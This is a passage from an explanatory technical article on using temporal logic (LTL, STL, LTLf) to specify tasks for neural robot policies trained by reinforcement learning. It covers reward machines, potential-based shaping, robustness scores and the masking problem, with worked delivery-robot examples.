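# Temporal-Logic Specifications and Learned Neural Policies

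## What a temporal-logic formula says and what a learned policy does

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how events must follow one another in time. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) proposed using it to prove computer programs correct, and roboticists later borrowed it to specify what a machine should do over a whole run. The controllers for such tasks are now often neural networks. A network learns its behaviour through training, and nobody can tell from its weights alone whether it will follow a rule.

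Engineers usually tell a learning robot what to do through demonstrations or a reward function, which gives it a number at each step. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) criticise both methods in their survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. A robot can get a high reward through behaviour its designer never intended, and neither method gives a concise way to specify a long task with ordered stages. A temporal-logic formula can be short even when the task is long, and it is either true or false of any given run.

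Take a delivery robot that moves about a flat floor. It must visit zone A to collect a parcel, then visit zone B to drop it off, and it must never enter zone D. In linear temporal logic (LTL) the task reads

F(A ∧ F B) ∧ G ¬D

where F stands for "eventually", G for "always", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not". Researchers train robots on tasks much like this one. The benchmark that Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) present in *SpecRLBench* includes an environment called ZoneEnv, in which a simulated robot must reach some coloured regions of a plane and avoid others, as an LTL formula prescribes.

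### The robot, its policy and its trace

The usual model of the robot's world is a Markov decision process (MDP). In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) define an MDP by its states, its actions, a starting state and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how the robot reached its current state. Yang and colleagues keep the sets of states and actions finite, which suits their proofs, but the definition also works for a robot on a floor, which has a continuum of positions, headings and speeds.

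A policy is the rule that chooses the actions. A standard, Markovian policy takes the current state and returns a probability for each action. A non-Markovian policy takes the whole history of states and actions. When the policy is a neural network, its input is a list of numbers describing the state (in ZoneEnv, laser range readings or camera pixels). Training adjusts the network's weights. One run of the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, ….

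Reinforcement learning, the standard method of training by trial and error, aims at a high discounted return:

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and the discount factor γ is below one. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 adds about 0.37 to the return if it arrives after 100 steps, and less than 0.01 if it arrives after 500. A typical algorithm runs the current policy many times, compares the returns, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actions that preceded higher returns more probable.

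The formula contains no coordinates, only atomic propositions, which are basic yes-or-no statements such as "the robot is in zone A". The labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions true in it. In ZoneEnv, L is a few lines of code that compare the robot's position with the boundaries of the regions. Applying L to each state of a trajectory in order gives the trace L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂) and so on. For example, if a robot starts on open floor, crosses A at step 2 and reaches B at step 4, its trace begins ∅, ∅, {A}, ∅, {B}. Whether a trajectory satisfies an LTL formula depends only on its trace.

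Yang and colleagues treat both rewards and LTL formulas as objectives. An objective is any function that assigns a number to an infinite trajectory, and a policy's value is the average of that number over its runs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the function is the discounted return. For LTL, it is 1 if the trace satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, so the policy's value is the satisfaction probability, the chance that a run satisfies the formula.

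### Linear temporal logic

Before 1977 the theory of program correctness dealt mostly with programs that take an input, compute and stop. An operating system does not stop, and Pnueli saw that its correctness lies in how it responds to events as they come. The pattern G(p → F q) captures this: whenever a request p arrives, a response q eventually follows. Pnueli needed only F and G, and noted that the approach extends even to "Robot driving programs" so long as the system changes in discrete steps. Current versions of LTL add X ("next") and U ("until"). The full grammar is small:

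φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | X φ | φ₁ U φ₂

where p is any atomic proposition. The meaning follows the same structure, and fixes when a formula is true at step i of a trace:

- p is true at step i if the label at step i contains p.
- ¬φ is true if φ is false, and φ₁ ∧ φ₂ is true if both parts are.
- X φ is true at step i if φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ₁ U φ₂ is true at step i if φ₂ is true at i or at some later step j, and φ₁ is true at every step from i up to, but not including, j.

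The other operators are abbreviations. F φ stands for "true U φ", and G φ stands for ¬F ¬φ, which means that φ holds at every step. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

We can evaluate the delivery formula from the inside outwards. On the trace above, where the robot stays on open floor forever after step 4, F B is true at steps 0 to 4 and false afterwards. A is true only at step 2, so A ∧ F B is also true only at step 2. F(A ∧ F B) is therefore true at step 0, and since D never occurs, the whole formula is true. If the two visits were swapped, the formula would be false because B would not occur at or after the step where A holds. It would also be false if the robot entered D at step 900, long after delivering the parcel.

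The rules settle some points that the English sentence leaves vague. The robot may pass through B before it goes to A, provided it returns to B afterward. "Eventually" includes the present, so if the two zones overlapped, one step inside the overlap would count as both visits. The ban on D is permanent. A designer who wanted it to end on delivery could write F(A ∧ F B) ∧ (¬D U (A ∧ (¬D U B))), which requires the robot to stay out of D until it reaches A, and from there until it reaches B. SpecRLBench uses many nested formulas of this kind, including one that requires the robot to avoid green until it reaches blue or magenta, and from there to avoid green until it reaches yellow.

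### Signal temporal logic

Pnueli's logic sets no deadlines, so F q holds whether a system responds within ten milliseconds or ten seconds. Maler and Ničković introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004 with electronic circuits in mind. It adds deadlines to the operators and real numbers to the propositions. *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, their later and fuller account, gives the example of a signal that must always stay below 6 in absolute value and, whenever a trigger rises, must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

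An STL formula is about a signal, a function that has a value at every moment of continuous time. The formula's basic statements are predicates, each given by a real-valued function μ of the state and true when μ ≥ 0. If zone A is a disc of radius one metre centred at c, a suitable predicate is μ_A = 1 − (distance in metres from the robot to c), which equals 0.6 when the robot is 40 centimetres from c and −2 when it is three metres away. Each temporal operator has a time interval I as a subscript. The formula φ₁ U_I φ₂ is true at time t if φ₂ is true at some time t′ ≥ t with t′ − t in I, and φ₁ is true throughout the time between t and t′. The operators F_I and G_I follow from U_I just as F and G do from U.

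Writing F≤30 for "at some moment within the next 30 seconds", and G≤60 likewise, the delivery task with a deadline becomes

F≤30(μ_A ≥ 0 ∧ F≤30 μ_B ≥ 0) ∧ G≤60 ¬(μ_D ≥ 0)

The robot must be in A at some moment in the first 30 seconds, be in B no more than 30 seconds after that moment, and stay out of D for the first minute. Suppose it enters A at 20 seconds, leaves at 22 and reaches B at 55. The formula is false, although the whole trip took less than a minute, because the robot reached B 33 seconds after it was last in A. If it had stayed in A until second 28, the formula would be true. The time limits also allow the robot to enter D at second 61, which the LTL version forbids because it bans D forever.

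STL also has a numerical semantics, called robustness, which measures by how much a signal satisfies or violates a formula. The true-or-false semantics uses only the sign of each predicate's value, not its magnitude.

### When is the verdict final?

LTL was originally defined over infinite traces, which suits an operating system, but training runs end. One solution is to pad the finite trace. In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna and Pnueli (1990) make a finished computation infinite by repeating its last state, or a dummy event, forever. Another is to change the semantics. LTL on finite traces (LTLf) keeps the same rules but requires every step they mention to exist within the trace. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) defines both LTL and LTLf, and the definitions differ only in this bound on length.

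For the delivery task this makes little difference. If the robot has been to A and then B without touching D when the episode ends, the formula is true both under LTLf and when the trace is padded with its last state. Other formulas change their meaning. At the last step of a finite trace, X φ is false whatever φ is, because there is no next step. LTLf therefore also has a "weak next" operator, as in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026), which is always true at the last step. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) notes that X ¬φ and ¬X φ are equivalent on infinite traces. At the last step of a finite trace, however, X ¬φ is false and ¬X φ is true.

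Patrol formulas lose more of their meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F A means that the robot keeps returning to A forever, but on a finite trace it means only that the robot is in A at the last step. One SpecRLBench formula requires endless visits to both blue and green while avoiding yellow and magenta. Under LTLf, it would require the robot to be in blue and green at once when the episode ends, which is impossible if the regions do not overlap. De Giacomo and Vardi warn in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, the standard reference on LTLf, that the logic is less expressive than it looks.

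A related difficulty with infinite traces is how much of a run the learner must watch before the formula's truth value can no longer change. Manna and Pnueli classified temporal properties by their finite prefixes, and three of these classes matter most for learning.

A safety formula, such as G ¬D, requires that something bad never happens. Any violation shows up after finitely many steps, and later behaviour cannot repair it. No finite run can establish that the formula is satisfied, because the robot might still enter D. A guarantee formula, such as F A, requires that something good happens at least once. Reaching A satisfies this formula permanently, but no finite run can establish a violation, because the robot may still reach A later.

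A finitary formula, in the sense that Yang and colleagues give the word, has a fixed number of steps H after which its truth is always settled, one way or the other. Their example is a ∧ X a, "a is true now and at the next step", where H is 2. The finitary formulas are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee formulas. They can be tedious to write in plain LTL: "a holds for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms. (Manna and Pnueli use "finitary" differently, for any set of finite sequences.)

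The delivery task combines a guarantee formula, F(A ∧ F B), with a safety formula, G ¬D. Manna and Pnueli call such combinations obligations. This is awkward for a learner because no finite run can prove success, since the robot could still enter D after the parcel reaches B. A finite run can prove failure, but only if the robot enters D. The STL version avoids this problem because all its intervals are bounded, so a minute of observation decides it. If a computer samples the run ten times a second and checks the formula at those samples, the sampled version is finitary with H = 601.

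Manna and Pnueli also warn against leaving out half of a specification. Their example is a rule that two processes must never use a resource at the same time. A system satisfies this rule if no process ever gets the resource. Similarly, if the robot's specification is only G ¬D, the robot can satisfy it by never moving.

### Where the formula and the training part ways

Suppose an engineer gives a reward of 1 at the end of each episode that satisfies the formula, and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then the satisfaction probability for episodes of that length, which seems the right quantity to maximise, but this reward is hard to learn from. An untrained robot moves more or less at random and may complete the delivery once in 10,000 episodes, or never. As long as every return is zero, the returns give no direction for shifting the weights. A run that collected the parcel and stopped a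 centimetre short of B gets the same zero as a run that never left the starting point. Training by small numerical steps works best with frequent, graded rewards, but the formula provides only one bit per run.

Rewards for single states come often enough, but they cannot express the task, because a function R(s) must give the same reward in B whether or not the robot has been to A. If only B is rewarded, the robot drives straight there. If A and B each give a reward of 1 per step, then with γ = 0.99 a robot that stays in A collects a discounted total of 100 from its arrival onwards, and leaving for B can only lower that. In SpecRLBench, Guo and colleagues set the default reward to zero and leave each user to supply one.

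Like the reward, the policy may need to depend on history. In a three-cell corridor, for example, A is on the left, B is on the right and the robot starts in the middle. It has three moves to make its delivery from A to B, and each move takes it one cell left or right. A policy with memory goes left, right, right and succeeds every time. A Markovian policy takes only the current cell as input, so it must go left with the same probability q on both visits to the middle cell. It therefore completes the delivery with probability q(1 − q), which is at most one quarter. Without the deadline, a policy that flips a coin in the middle cell will eventually complete the delivery, but one that always makes the same choice there never will. Yang and colleagues state that the best policy for an LTL objective is non-Markovian in general, whereas for discounted reward it need not be.

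Giving the network memory, for example by including recent observations in its input, removes the obstacle in principle. But the network would still have to learn which part of its past matters from a reward that it almost never receives. In the corridor, the relevant part is a single bit, whether the robot has been to A yet, and the formula already determines it.

Researchers have developed four main ways of bringing the formula and the policy together:

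- The first view turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine whose state records how far the task has got, and rewards the policy for progress through it.
- The second view takes the formula in STL and rewards the policy for its robustness, so that a near miss scores better than a distant one.
- The third view gives the formula to the network as an input alongside the state, so that one policy can carry out many tasks, including some that it never met in training.
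- The fourth view keeps the formula outside the network, where a separate program blocks actions that would break it or a verifier checks the trained policy against it.

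## First view: turn the formula into an automaton and reward progress through it

A programmer has to write a robot's reward function because the robot can't sense reward in its surroundings, yet the learning algorithm usually receives only the number the function returns at each step. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, see little reason to hide the function's structure from the algorithm, which could learn faster if it had access to the stages of the task. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, add that a formula brings in expert knowledge without the bias of demonstrations, since the person demonstrating may mistake a decent solution for the best one. Both groups encode the stages in an automaton, which supplies the memory that an ordinary policy lacks.

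### The automaton and the product

An automaton has a finite set of states, and each label in the trace moves it from one state to the next. The delivery formula, F(A ∧ F B) ∧ G ¬D, needs four:

- q₀: the robot has not yet been to A. A label containing A moves the automaton to q₁, or straight to q₂ if the label contains B as well.
- q₁: the robot has the parcel but has not delivered it. A label containing B moves the automaton to q₂.
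- q₂: the robot has delivered the parcel.
- q₃: the robot has entered D. The automaton never leaves this state.

Any label containing D leads from q₀, q₁ or q₂ to q₃. All other labels leave the state unchanged. The automaton starts in q₀, and q₂ is its only accepting state, so a finite trace satisfies the formula exactly when its last label leaves the automaton in q₂. The trace ∅, ∅, {A}, ∅, {B} takes the automaton through q₀, q₀, q₁, q₁ and q₂, so the trace satisfies the formula.

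The next step is to run the automaton alongside the environment. Each state of the combined problem, called the product, is a pair (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. When the robot takes action a in s, the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability, and the automaton follows the transition from q that matches the label of s′. The product is an ordinary Markov decision process because q holds everything about the past that matters to the formula.

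In the three-cell corridor, a Markovian policy succeeded at most a quarter of the time because it had to treat both visits to the middle cell alike. In the product, these visits are different states, (middle, q₀) and (middle, q₁). A policy that goes left in the first and right in the second always succeeds and needs no memory of its own.

Hasanbeig and colleagues construct the product "on the fly" instead of building all of it in advance. The program stores the current automaton state and updates it after each step. Their method also works without a model of the environment's transition probabilities, which earlier methods had to learn first.

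### From automaton to reward machine

A reward machine is an automaton with a reward on each transition. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the example of an office robot that must fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine gives a reward of 1 when the coffee arrives and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends when the robot delivers the coffee or breaks a decoration. The same design works for the parcel robot, which gets a reward of 1 on entering q₂ and 0 otherwise, with the episode ending in q₂ or q₃. This changes the task slightly, because the ban on D now ends at delivery. A designer who wants the ban to be permanent must let the episode continue after delivery and give the reward only at its end.

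*LTL and Beyond*, by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, proposes reward machines as a common format for many specification languages. LTLf formulas, regular expressions and parts of some programming languages translate into automata, and a designer can attach a reward to each formula and merge the results into one machine. A learning algorithm written for reward machines therefore works for all of these languages. Other researchers have built reward machines from STL formulas.

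The product gives the policy its memory, but the reward is as rare as before. A bonus for reaching A would make rewards more frequent, though it can also change which policy is best. If the bonus is large, the best policy may take a quick route to A that makes the delivery harder.

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. The designer assigns a number Φ(q), the potential, to each machine state and replaces the reward r for a move from q to q′ with

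r′ = r + γΦ(q′) − Φ(q)

Suppose that Φ is 0.5 in q₁ and 0 in the other states, and that γ is 0.9. The four moves of the example run then earn:

| Move | New label | Machine state | Reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ | q₀ → q₀ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | {A} | q₀ → q₁ | 0 | 0.45 |
| 3 | ∅ | q₁ → q₁ | 0 | −0.05 |
| 4 | {B} | q₁ → q₂ | 1 | 0.5 |

The robot now receives a reward as soon as it collects the parcel and a small penalty for each step without progress, but the discounted total is still 0.729 in both columns. When we add up the shaped rewards, every potential except the starting state's is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting state's remains. Shaping therefore changes the total for every run from the same start by the same constant, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999 for potentials on environment states,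 and Camacho and colleagues use the product to apply it to machine states.

They compute their own potentials automatically. The procedure treats the reward machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can pick any label, computes the best discounted reward obtainable from each machine state, and negates it. For the coffee task, with γ = 0.9, this gives −0.9 before the coffee, −1 after it, and 0 in the two final states. It is a stretch to say that the resulting shaped rewards encourage progress, since picking up the coffee earns 0, while waiting beforehand earns 0.09 a step and breaking a decoration earns 0.9 or 1. The theorem still holds, because a robot that breaks a decoration and one that waits forever both collect a discounted total of 0.9, while one that delivers the coffee collects 0.9 plus its original discounted reward.

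### One experience, many lessons

The second technique reuses experience. Suppose the robot, still without the parcel, moves from open floor into B. The machine is in q₀, so the move earns nothing. However, the program can work out that the same move in q₁ would have completed the delivery and earned a reward of 1. The robot's physical movement doesn't depend on the machine state, so this imagined experience is as accurate as the real one, and the robot can use it to learn how to deliver a parcel before it has collected one.

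Toro Icarte and colleagues call these "counterfactual experiences." An earlier version of the idea, QRM, learns a separate value function for each machine state, which estimates the future reward of each action in that state. It updates all of these functions after every step. When the values fit in a table, QRM converges to an optimal policy. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from experience its current policy did not produce.

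Camacho and colleagues compared ordinary Q-learning, QRM, and QRM with their automatic shaping in three environments, running each method 30 times in each environment. QRM did far better than Q-learning. The Q-learning agent also had the machine state as an input, so most of QRM's advantage came from reusing experience rather than from having memory. Shaping improved QRM further in two grid worlds. It made no difference in WaterWorld, where an agent moves around a box and touches coloured balls in a given order. WaterWorld was the only environment in which they used neural networks.

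A third technique gives each edge of the machine its own policy. One sub-policy learns to reach A, another learns to reach B, and a higher-level policy chooses among them. Each sub-policy has a short task and frequent rewards, which speeds up learning. But a sub-policy trained only to reach A will enter A on the nearest side, even if that is the side farthest from B.

### Tasks that never end

For a patrol such as G F A, no final state can mark success. The automaton has two states, "in A now" and "not in A now", and the first is accepting. The rule for infinite traces is Büchi acceptance, which accepts a trace if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. The rule also works for the delivery automaton, because a robot that delivers and stays out of D remains in q₂ forever, while one that enters D never returns to q₂.

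No deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise F G A, which requires the robot to enter A at some point and stay forever, because it is never possible to tell from the trace so far that the robot has settled for good. Hasanbeig and colleagues and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) therefore use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton for such formulas. Its first part allows guesses, and its second part is deterministic and contains all the accepting states. In the product, the guess becomes an extra action, which the policy can take at any step to declare that the robot will stay in A from then on. If the robot later leaves A, the automaton enters a dead state.

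Algorithms for such tasks usually give a reward for each visit to an accepting state, and whether this reward is correct depends on how the algorithm discounts later visits. Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment, maximising their reward is asymptotically equivalent to maximising the probability of satisfying the formula. They offer no such theorem for continuous states, where the evidence is experimental, and say that none is possible in general.

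### Neural policies over the product

A neural policy receives the automaton state as a few extra inputs. A network that steers the delivery robot, for example, receives the robot's sensor readings and four more numbers, which are (0, 1, 0, 0) when the automaton is in q₁. Toro Icarte and colleagues combine this input with standard deep-learning algorithms and add the counterfactual experiences to the store of past steps from which the network learns. Two recent lines of work go further and use the real-valued quantities behind the labels.

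Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, use a simulator that computes how a small change in each action would alter the later states. If the reward also varied smoothly with the state, the algorithm could calculate which way to adjust the network's weights instead of estimating this from many noisy returns. An automaton prevents this calculation because its state changes abruptly at the edge of a zone.

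They soften the labels. Each proposition has the form g(s) > 0, and the program treats it as true with probability 1/(1 + exp(−g(s))). With the predicate μ_A from the STL version of the delivery task, a robot 40 centimetres from the centre of A (μ_A = 0.6) is in A with probability 0.65, and a robot three metres away (μ_A = −2) is in A with probability 0.12. The automaton is then in a weighted mixture of states. If we ignore B and D, one step at three metres shifts 12% of the weight from q₀ to q₁, and a step taken slightly closer shifts slightly more. The reward is proportional to the weight on the accepting states, so it has a usable slope everywhere.

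The danger is that small errors accumulate. After ten steps at three metres, 72% of the weight would be in q₁, although the robot has never touched A. A steeper function reduces the leak but also flattens the slope far from the boundary, and Bozkurt and colleagues list the choice of function as something to tune. They also give a bound on the gap between the soft return and the exact one:

1 / (1 + (1 − β)/(1 − p)ⁿ)

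Here n is the number of propositions, β is the discount factor in accepting states, and p is the probability that the program assigns to a proposition that holds by a chosen margin. With n = 3 and β = p = 0.99, the bound is about 0.0001. However, the proof assumes the worst case is a step at which all n propositions are wrong at once. For the task F A, one wrong proposition is enough to cause an error. A robot that waits forever outside A, with a 1% error at each step, earns an exact return of 0 and a soft return that approaches 1 when the discount factor outside accepting states is close enough to one. The bound therefore fails for this simple formula, and the argument for soft labels depends on the experiments.

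Bozkurt and colleagues got strong results when they trained a cart with a hinged pole and three simulated legged robots (Hopper, Cheetah and Ant), using five random seeds for each. The legged robots had to keep their torso above a critical height at all times, repeatedly return to a safer height, accelerate to a target speed and then stop. The automaton for this task has four states with 16 transitions each, and only four of the 64 transitions give a reward. The researchers compared two algorithms that use simulator gradients, SHAC and AHAC, with two standard ones, PPO and SAC. The returns lie between 0 and 1 and are a proxy for the satisfaction probability. On the cart and on Hopper, the gradient methods passed 0.8 within 20 million steps. PPO needed all 100 million steps to converge on Hopper, and SAC learned nothing useful on the cart with any seed. On Cheetah, the gradient methods passed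 0.9, while PPO converged to a worse policy.

Simulator gradients alone do not explain the gain, because SHAC and AHAC mostly did worse than PPO and SAC when trained on the exact, jumping rewards. The robots themselves were not the obstacle either, since all four algorithms passed 0.9 when the task was only to reach a single target. The same softening worked on reward machines. After three million steps on two Cheetah tasks, SHAC reached returns of about 15,400 and 21,100, against roughly 8,300 and 9,100 for the best methods of Toro Icarte and colleagues, which had no simulator gradients to use. The approach needs a differentiable simulator and doesn't extend to discrete environments.

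In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) put the arithmetic into the formula. Normally someone writes separate code to decide when "the robot is in A" is true. In their first-order version of LTLf, the formula contains the inequality, for example (x + 0.2)² + (y + 0.08)² < 0.03², and a general-purpose solver evaluates it at each step. The full logic is undecidable, so they drop the operators that refer to a variable's value at the next step. The remaining fragment translates into an ordinary automaton, and a new task requires only a new formula.

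Having the target's coordinates in the formula also allows hindsight experience replay, a standard remedy for rare rewards. After a failed run, the program relabels the place where the robot ended up as the goal and learns from the run as a success. Olivieri and colleagues combine this with counterfactual experience by copying each run once for every automaton state and then adding a hindsight version of each copy.

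They tested the combination on four parking tasks and three tasks for a two-jointed arm, with 20 runs of each method. Plain learning on the product failed completely on the harder parking tasks. Counterfactual experience worked well with larger automata but did worse than hindsight replay when the goal itself was hard to reach. Only the combined method learned the hardest parking task, in which a car had to pass two checkpoints in either order and then park in a marked spot at the correct angle. With the arm, no method was best throughout, though the combination learned faster on two of the three tasks.

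### Size and counting

The main objection to this approach is the automaton's size. The formula for "visit ten zones in any order" is short, F z₁ ∧ F z₂ ∧ … ∧ F z₁₀, but the automaton needs a state for each set of zones already visited, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. With 20 zones it needs over a million. Other formulas are worse. Camacho and colleagues give the worst case for LTLf as doubly exponential in formula size, though they add that translation tools work well in practice. Hasanbeig and colleagues chose limit-deterministic automata partly because these are only exponential in size for formulas with no "until" inside an "always". Tracking the automaton on the fly saves memory, but the policy still has to learn what to do in each state it reaches, and counterfactual experience multiplies the experience from each step by the number of states.

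The other complaint is that a finite automaton can't count without limit. Suppose the robot may collect any number of parcels from A and must then make exactly that many deliveries to B. An automaton with 100 states can't keep count once the number of parcels is large enough. This is a fair criticism of reward machines as a general format for rewards, but it has less force against translating formulas, because LTL can't express the task either.

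*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second complaint by adding a stack, a pile of symbols that the machine can add to or remove from only at the top. To count parcels, the machine adds a symbol for each collection and removes one for each delivery. The task is complete when the stack is empty.

A policy that takes the whole stack as input must handle an enormous number of cases. In one task, an agent must find a treasure in a maze and return by exactly the same path. The machine stores each move on the stack, and with four directions there are 4ⁿ possible stacks after n moves. But on the way back the agent only needs to reverse the most recent move, so the top symbol is enough. A policy that saw only the top symbol learned mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells, while one that saw the full stack learned only the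 smallest. Another type of machine, which stores the path in numerical counters, also learned nothing larger than the smallest maze. It was at a disadvantage because encoding a path takes exponentially many operations and the episodes had a time limit.

Looking only at the top few symbols of the stack can reduce the reward. Varricchione and colleagues give a test for whether it does, but the test requires first solving the full problem with a limit on the stack's height.

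They also trained neural policies in a version of WaterWorld. After touching eight numbered balls, the agent must touch two others in an order that depends on whether each number was odd or even, working back from the latest. On the larger map, the agent with the stack machine succeeded consistently from about the twentieth training episode, while a recurrent network, which has to learn what to remember, never learned the task. But a stack doesn't shrink the automata that come from long formulas, and someone still has to design the machine.

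### Learning a substitute for the automaton

*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) uses no automaton and trains two networks. The predictor takes the run so far and estimates the probability that the current policy will satisfy the specification at some later step. The actor chooses actions based on the current state and the predictor's internal features, the list of numbers from which the predictor computes its estimate. Training the predictor requires only finished runs and a yes-or-no label for whether each one satisfied the specification.

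Progress through a task changes the probability of completing it. A robot halfway between A and B has a better chance of finishing if it is already carrying the parcel, so an accurate predictor must reflect whether it is. Brozovich and colleagues prove a theorem based on this idea, under a distinguishability assumption. In every environment state, the satisfaction probabilities for any two different automaton states must differ by more than 4ε, where ε is the predictor's largest error. Two histories that end in the same environment state then have the same automaton state exactly when their predictions lie within 2ε of each other. Some policy based on the current environment state and the predictor's features is therefore as good as the best policy with access to the whole history.

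The assumption is hard to satisfy. At the start of training the robot almost never succeeds, so all automaton states have a satisfaction probability near zero and the predictor has no basis for distinguishing them. The assumption can also fail when the task is symmetric. If the task is to visit A and B in either order, a robot midway between them may have the same chance of success whether it has already visited A or B, but it should go to B in the first case and A in the second. The predictor's features might still differ between the two cases, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

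In the experiments, the method did well without the guarantee. A simulated four-legged robot had to keep visiting two landmarks, go to a third whenever it had touched a fourth, avoid a fifth, and not collide with another robot. Actor-Predictor earned an average reward of 0.0905, compared with 0.0724 and 0.0566 for CyclER and LCER, two methods that were given the automaton. It converged the slowest of the three because it had no shaped reward and had to learn the stages itself.

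The second task was to complete one errand n times and then another errand exactly n times, with a higher reward for larger n. Four of five training runs reached n = 9, and the fifth got stuck at n = 1. CyclER, whose automaton needed 137 states to count to its limit of 15, reached n = 2. Standard PPO stayed at about 1, as did GRPO, the algorithm on which the actor's training is based.

It is less clear that the predictor caused this result. Brozovich and colleagues also gave exponentially more weight to runs with high rewards, and when they removed this weighting, their method scored 1.0, the same as plain GRPO. They do not report testing GRPO with the weighting but without the predictor. The choice of network also mattered, since the average on the counting task fell to 0.2 or less when they replaced their preferred Mamba network with a Transformer or an LSTM.

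A linear classifier trained on the predictor's internal numbers gives more direct evidence that the features contain the automaton state. It recovered the true state more than 99% of the time on two tasks for the four-legged robot. On the counting task its accuracy averaged 94%, with a standard deviation of ten points. The classifier needs the true automaton states as training data, so an engineer cannot use it to check the robot's estimate of its progress when the automaton is too large to build.

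## Second view: reward the policy for how strongly it satisfies the formula

Once the robot has the parcel, the formula's verdict and the automaton's state are the same whether a run ends just short of B or three metres away. The predicates in the STL version of the task contain these distances. Robustness combines them into a single number for the whole run, so an algorithm that compares returns can still compare runs when all of them fail.

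### Computing robustness

The standard definition goes back to Fainekos and Pappas (2009) and to Donzé and Maler (2010). It follows the structure of the formula, just as the true-or-false semantics does, and gives each subformula φ a score ρ(φ, t) at each time t:

- A predicate μ ≥ 0 scores the value of μ at time t.
- ¬φ scores −ρ(φ, t).
- φ₁ ∧ φ₂ scores the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t). An "or" scores the larger.
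- G_I φ scores the lowest value of ρ(φ, t′) over all times t′ with t′ − t in I.
- F_I φ scores the highest value of ρ(φ, t′) over the same times.
- For φ₁ U_I φ₂, take each time t′ with t′ − t in I and find the smaller of two numbers: ρ(φ₂, t′), and the lowest score of φ₁ between t and t′. The formula scores the highest result.

A formula is true if its score is positive and false if its score is negative. A score of zero is inconclusive, because μ ≥ 0 and its negation then both score 0. The size of the score is a margin of safety. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, explain that a signal with robustness ε > 0 still satisfies the formula after any disturbance that keeps it within ε of the original signal.

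Suppose the delivery robot gets 0.3 metres inside A, later stops 0.2 metres short of B, and keeps at least 0.4 metres clear of D, all within the time limits. At its deepest point in A, μ_A is 0.3. The highest value of μ_B in the next 30 seconds is −0.2, so "in A now, and in B within 30 seconds" scores −0.2 at that moment. No other moment scores higher, because the robot never gets closer to B, so the delivery part of the formula scores −0.2. The highest value of μ_D is −0.4, so the ban on D scores 0.4. The robustness of the whole formula is the smaller of these two scores, −0.2. If the robot had stopped 1.5 metres short of B, the robustness would have been −1.5.

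### Masking

In this example the score depends only on the distance to B. If the robot doubled its clearance from D, or drove 0.9 metres into A, the robustness would still be −0.2. Masking is a bigger problem when several parts of the formula fail at once. A robot that stops 0.2 metres short of B and cuts 0.5 metres into D scores −0.5, and it would still score −0.5 if it learned to reach B.

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, looked for a better way to score "and" than taking the minimum. They wanted an operator that was sound (the sign is always right), idempotent (combining equal scores gives that same score) and smooth, and proved that none can be all three. Suppose one part scores exactly 0 and the other scores above 0. The combined score has to change sign when the first part does, so it must be 0. Therefore, when both parts score 0, raising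 either one alone leaves the combined score at 0. If the operator is smooth, raising both by a tiny ε must then raise the combined score by much less than ε, but idempotence requires a rise of exactly ε.

They settled for an operator that is smooth wherever a single part has the lowest score. When the lowest score m is negative, it is

Σ m·e^(dᵢ)·e^(νdᵢ) / Σ e^(νdᵢ), where dᵢ = (ρᵢ − m)/m

and a larger ν brings it closer to the minimum. With ν = 3, the value they used, two parts at −0.2 give −0.2. If one part rises to −0.1, the minimum doesn't move, while the new operator gives −0.186. If the same part rises further, to 0.4, the result falls back to about −0.2. A robot that is halfway out of D can thus score higher than one that is well clear of it. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that this is unavoidable for any operator with all the properties on their list, which also included some credit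 for improving any one of several equal parts.

The experiment tested three operators on a simulated point robot that had to visit each of two small circles at least once every four seconds. One of the two possible timetables requires the robot to cross between the circles slightly faster than it can. The table gives the share of 25 runs that found the feasible timetable, with and without a feedback controller nudging the robot towards that timetable.

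| Operator for "and" | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| New operator | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The new operator reached satisfaction 20 to 25% sooner than the minimum, but without guidance it led to the impossible timetable more often. This is weak evidence for replacing the minimum in general, because it comes from one small task in which the algorithm adjusted a schedule of control inputs, not a neural network.

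### Smoothing and the sign

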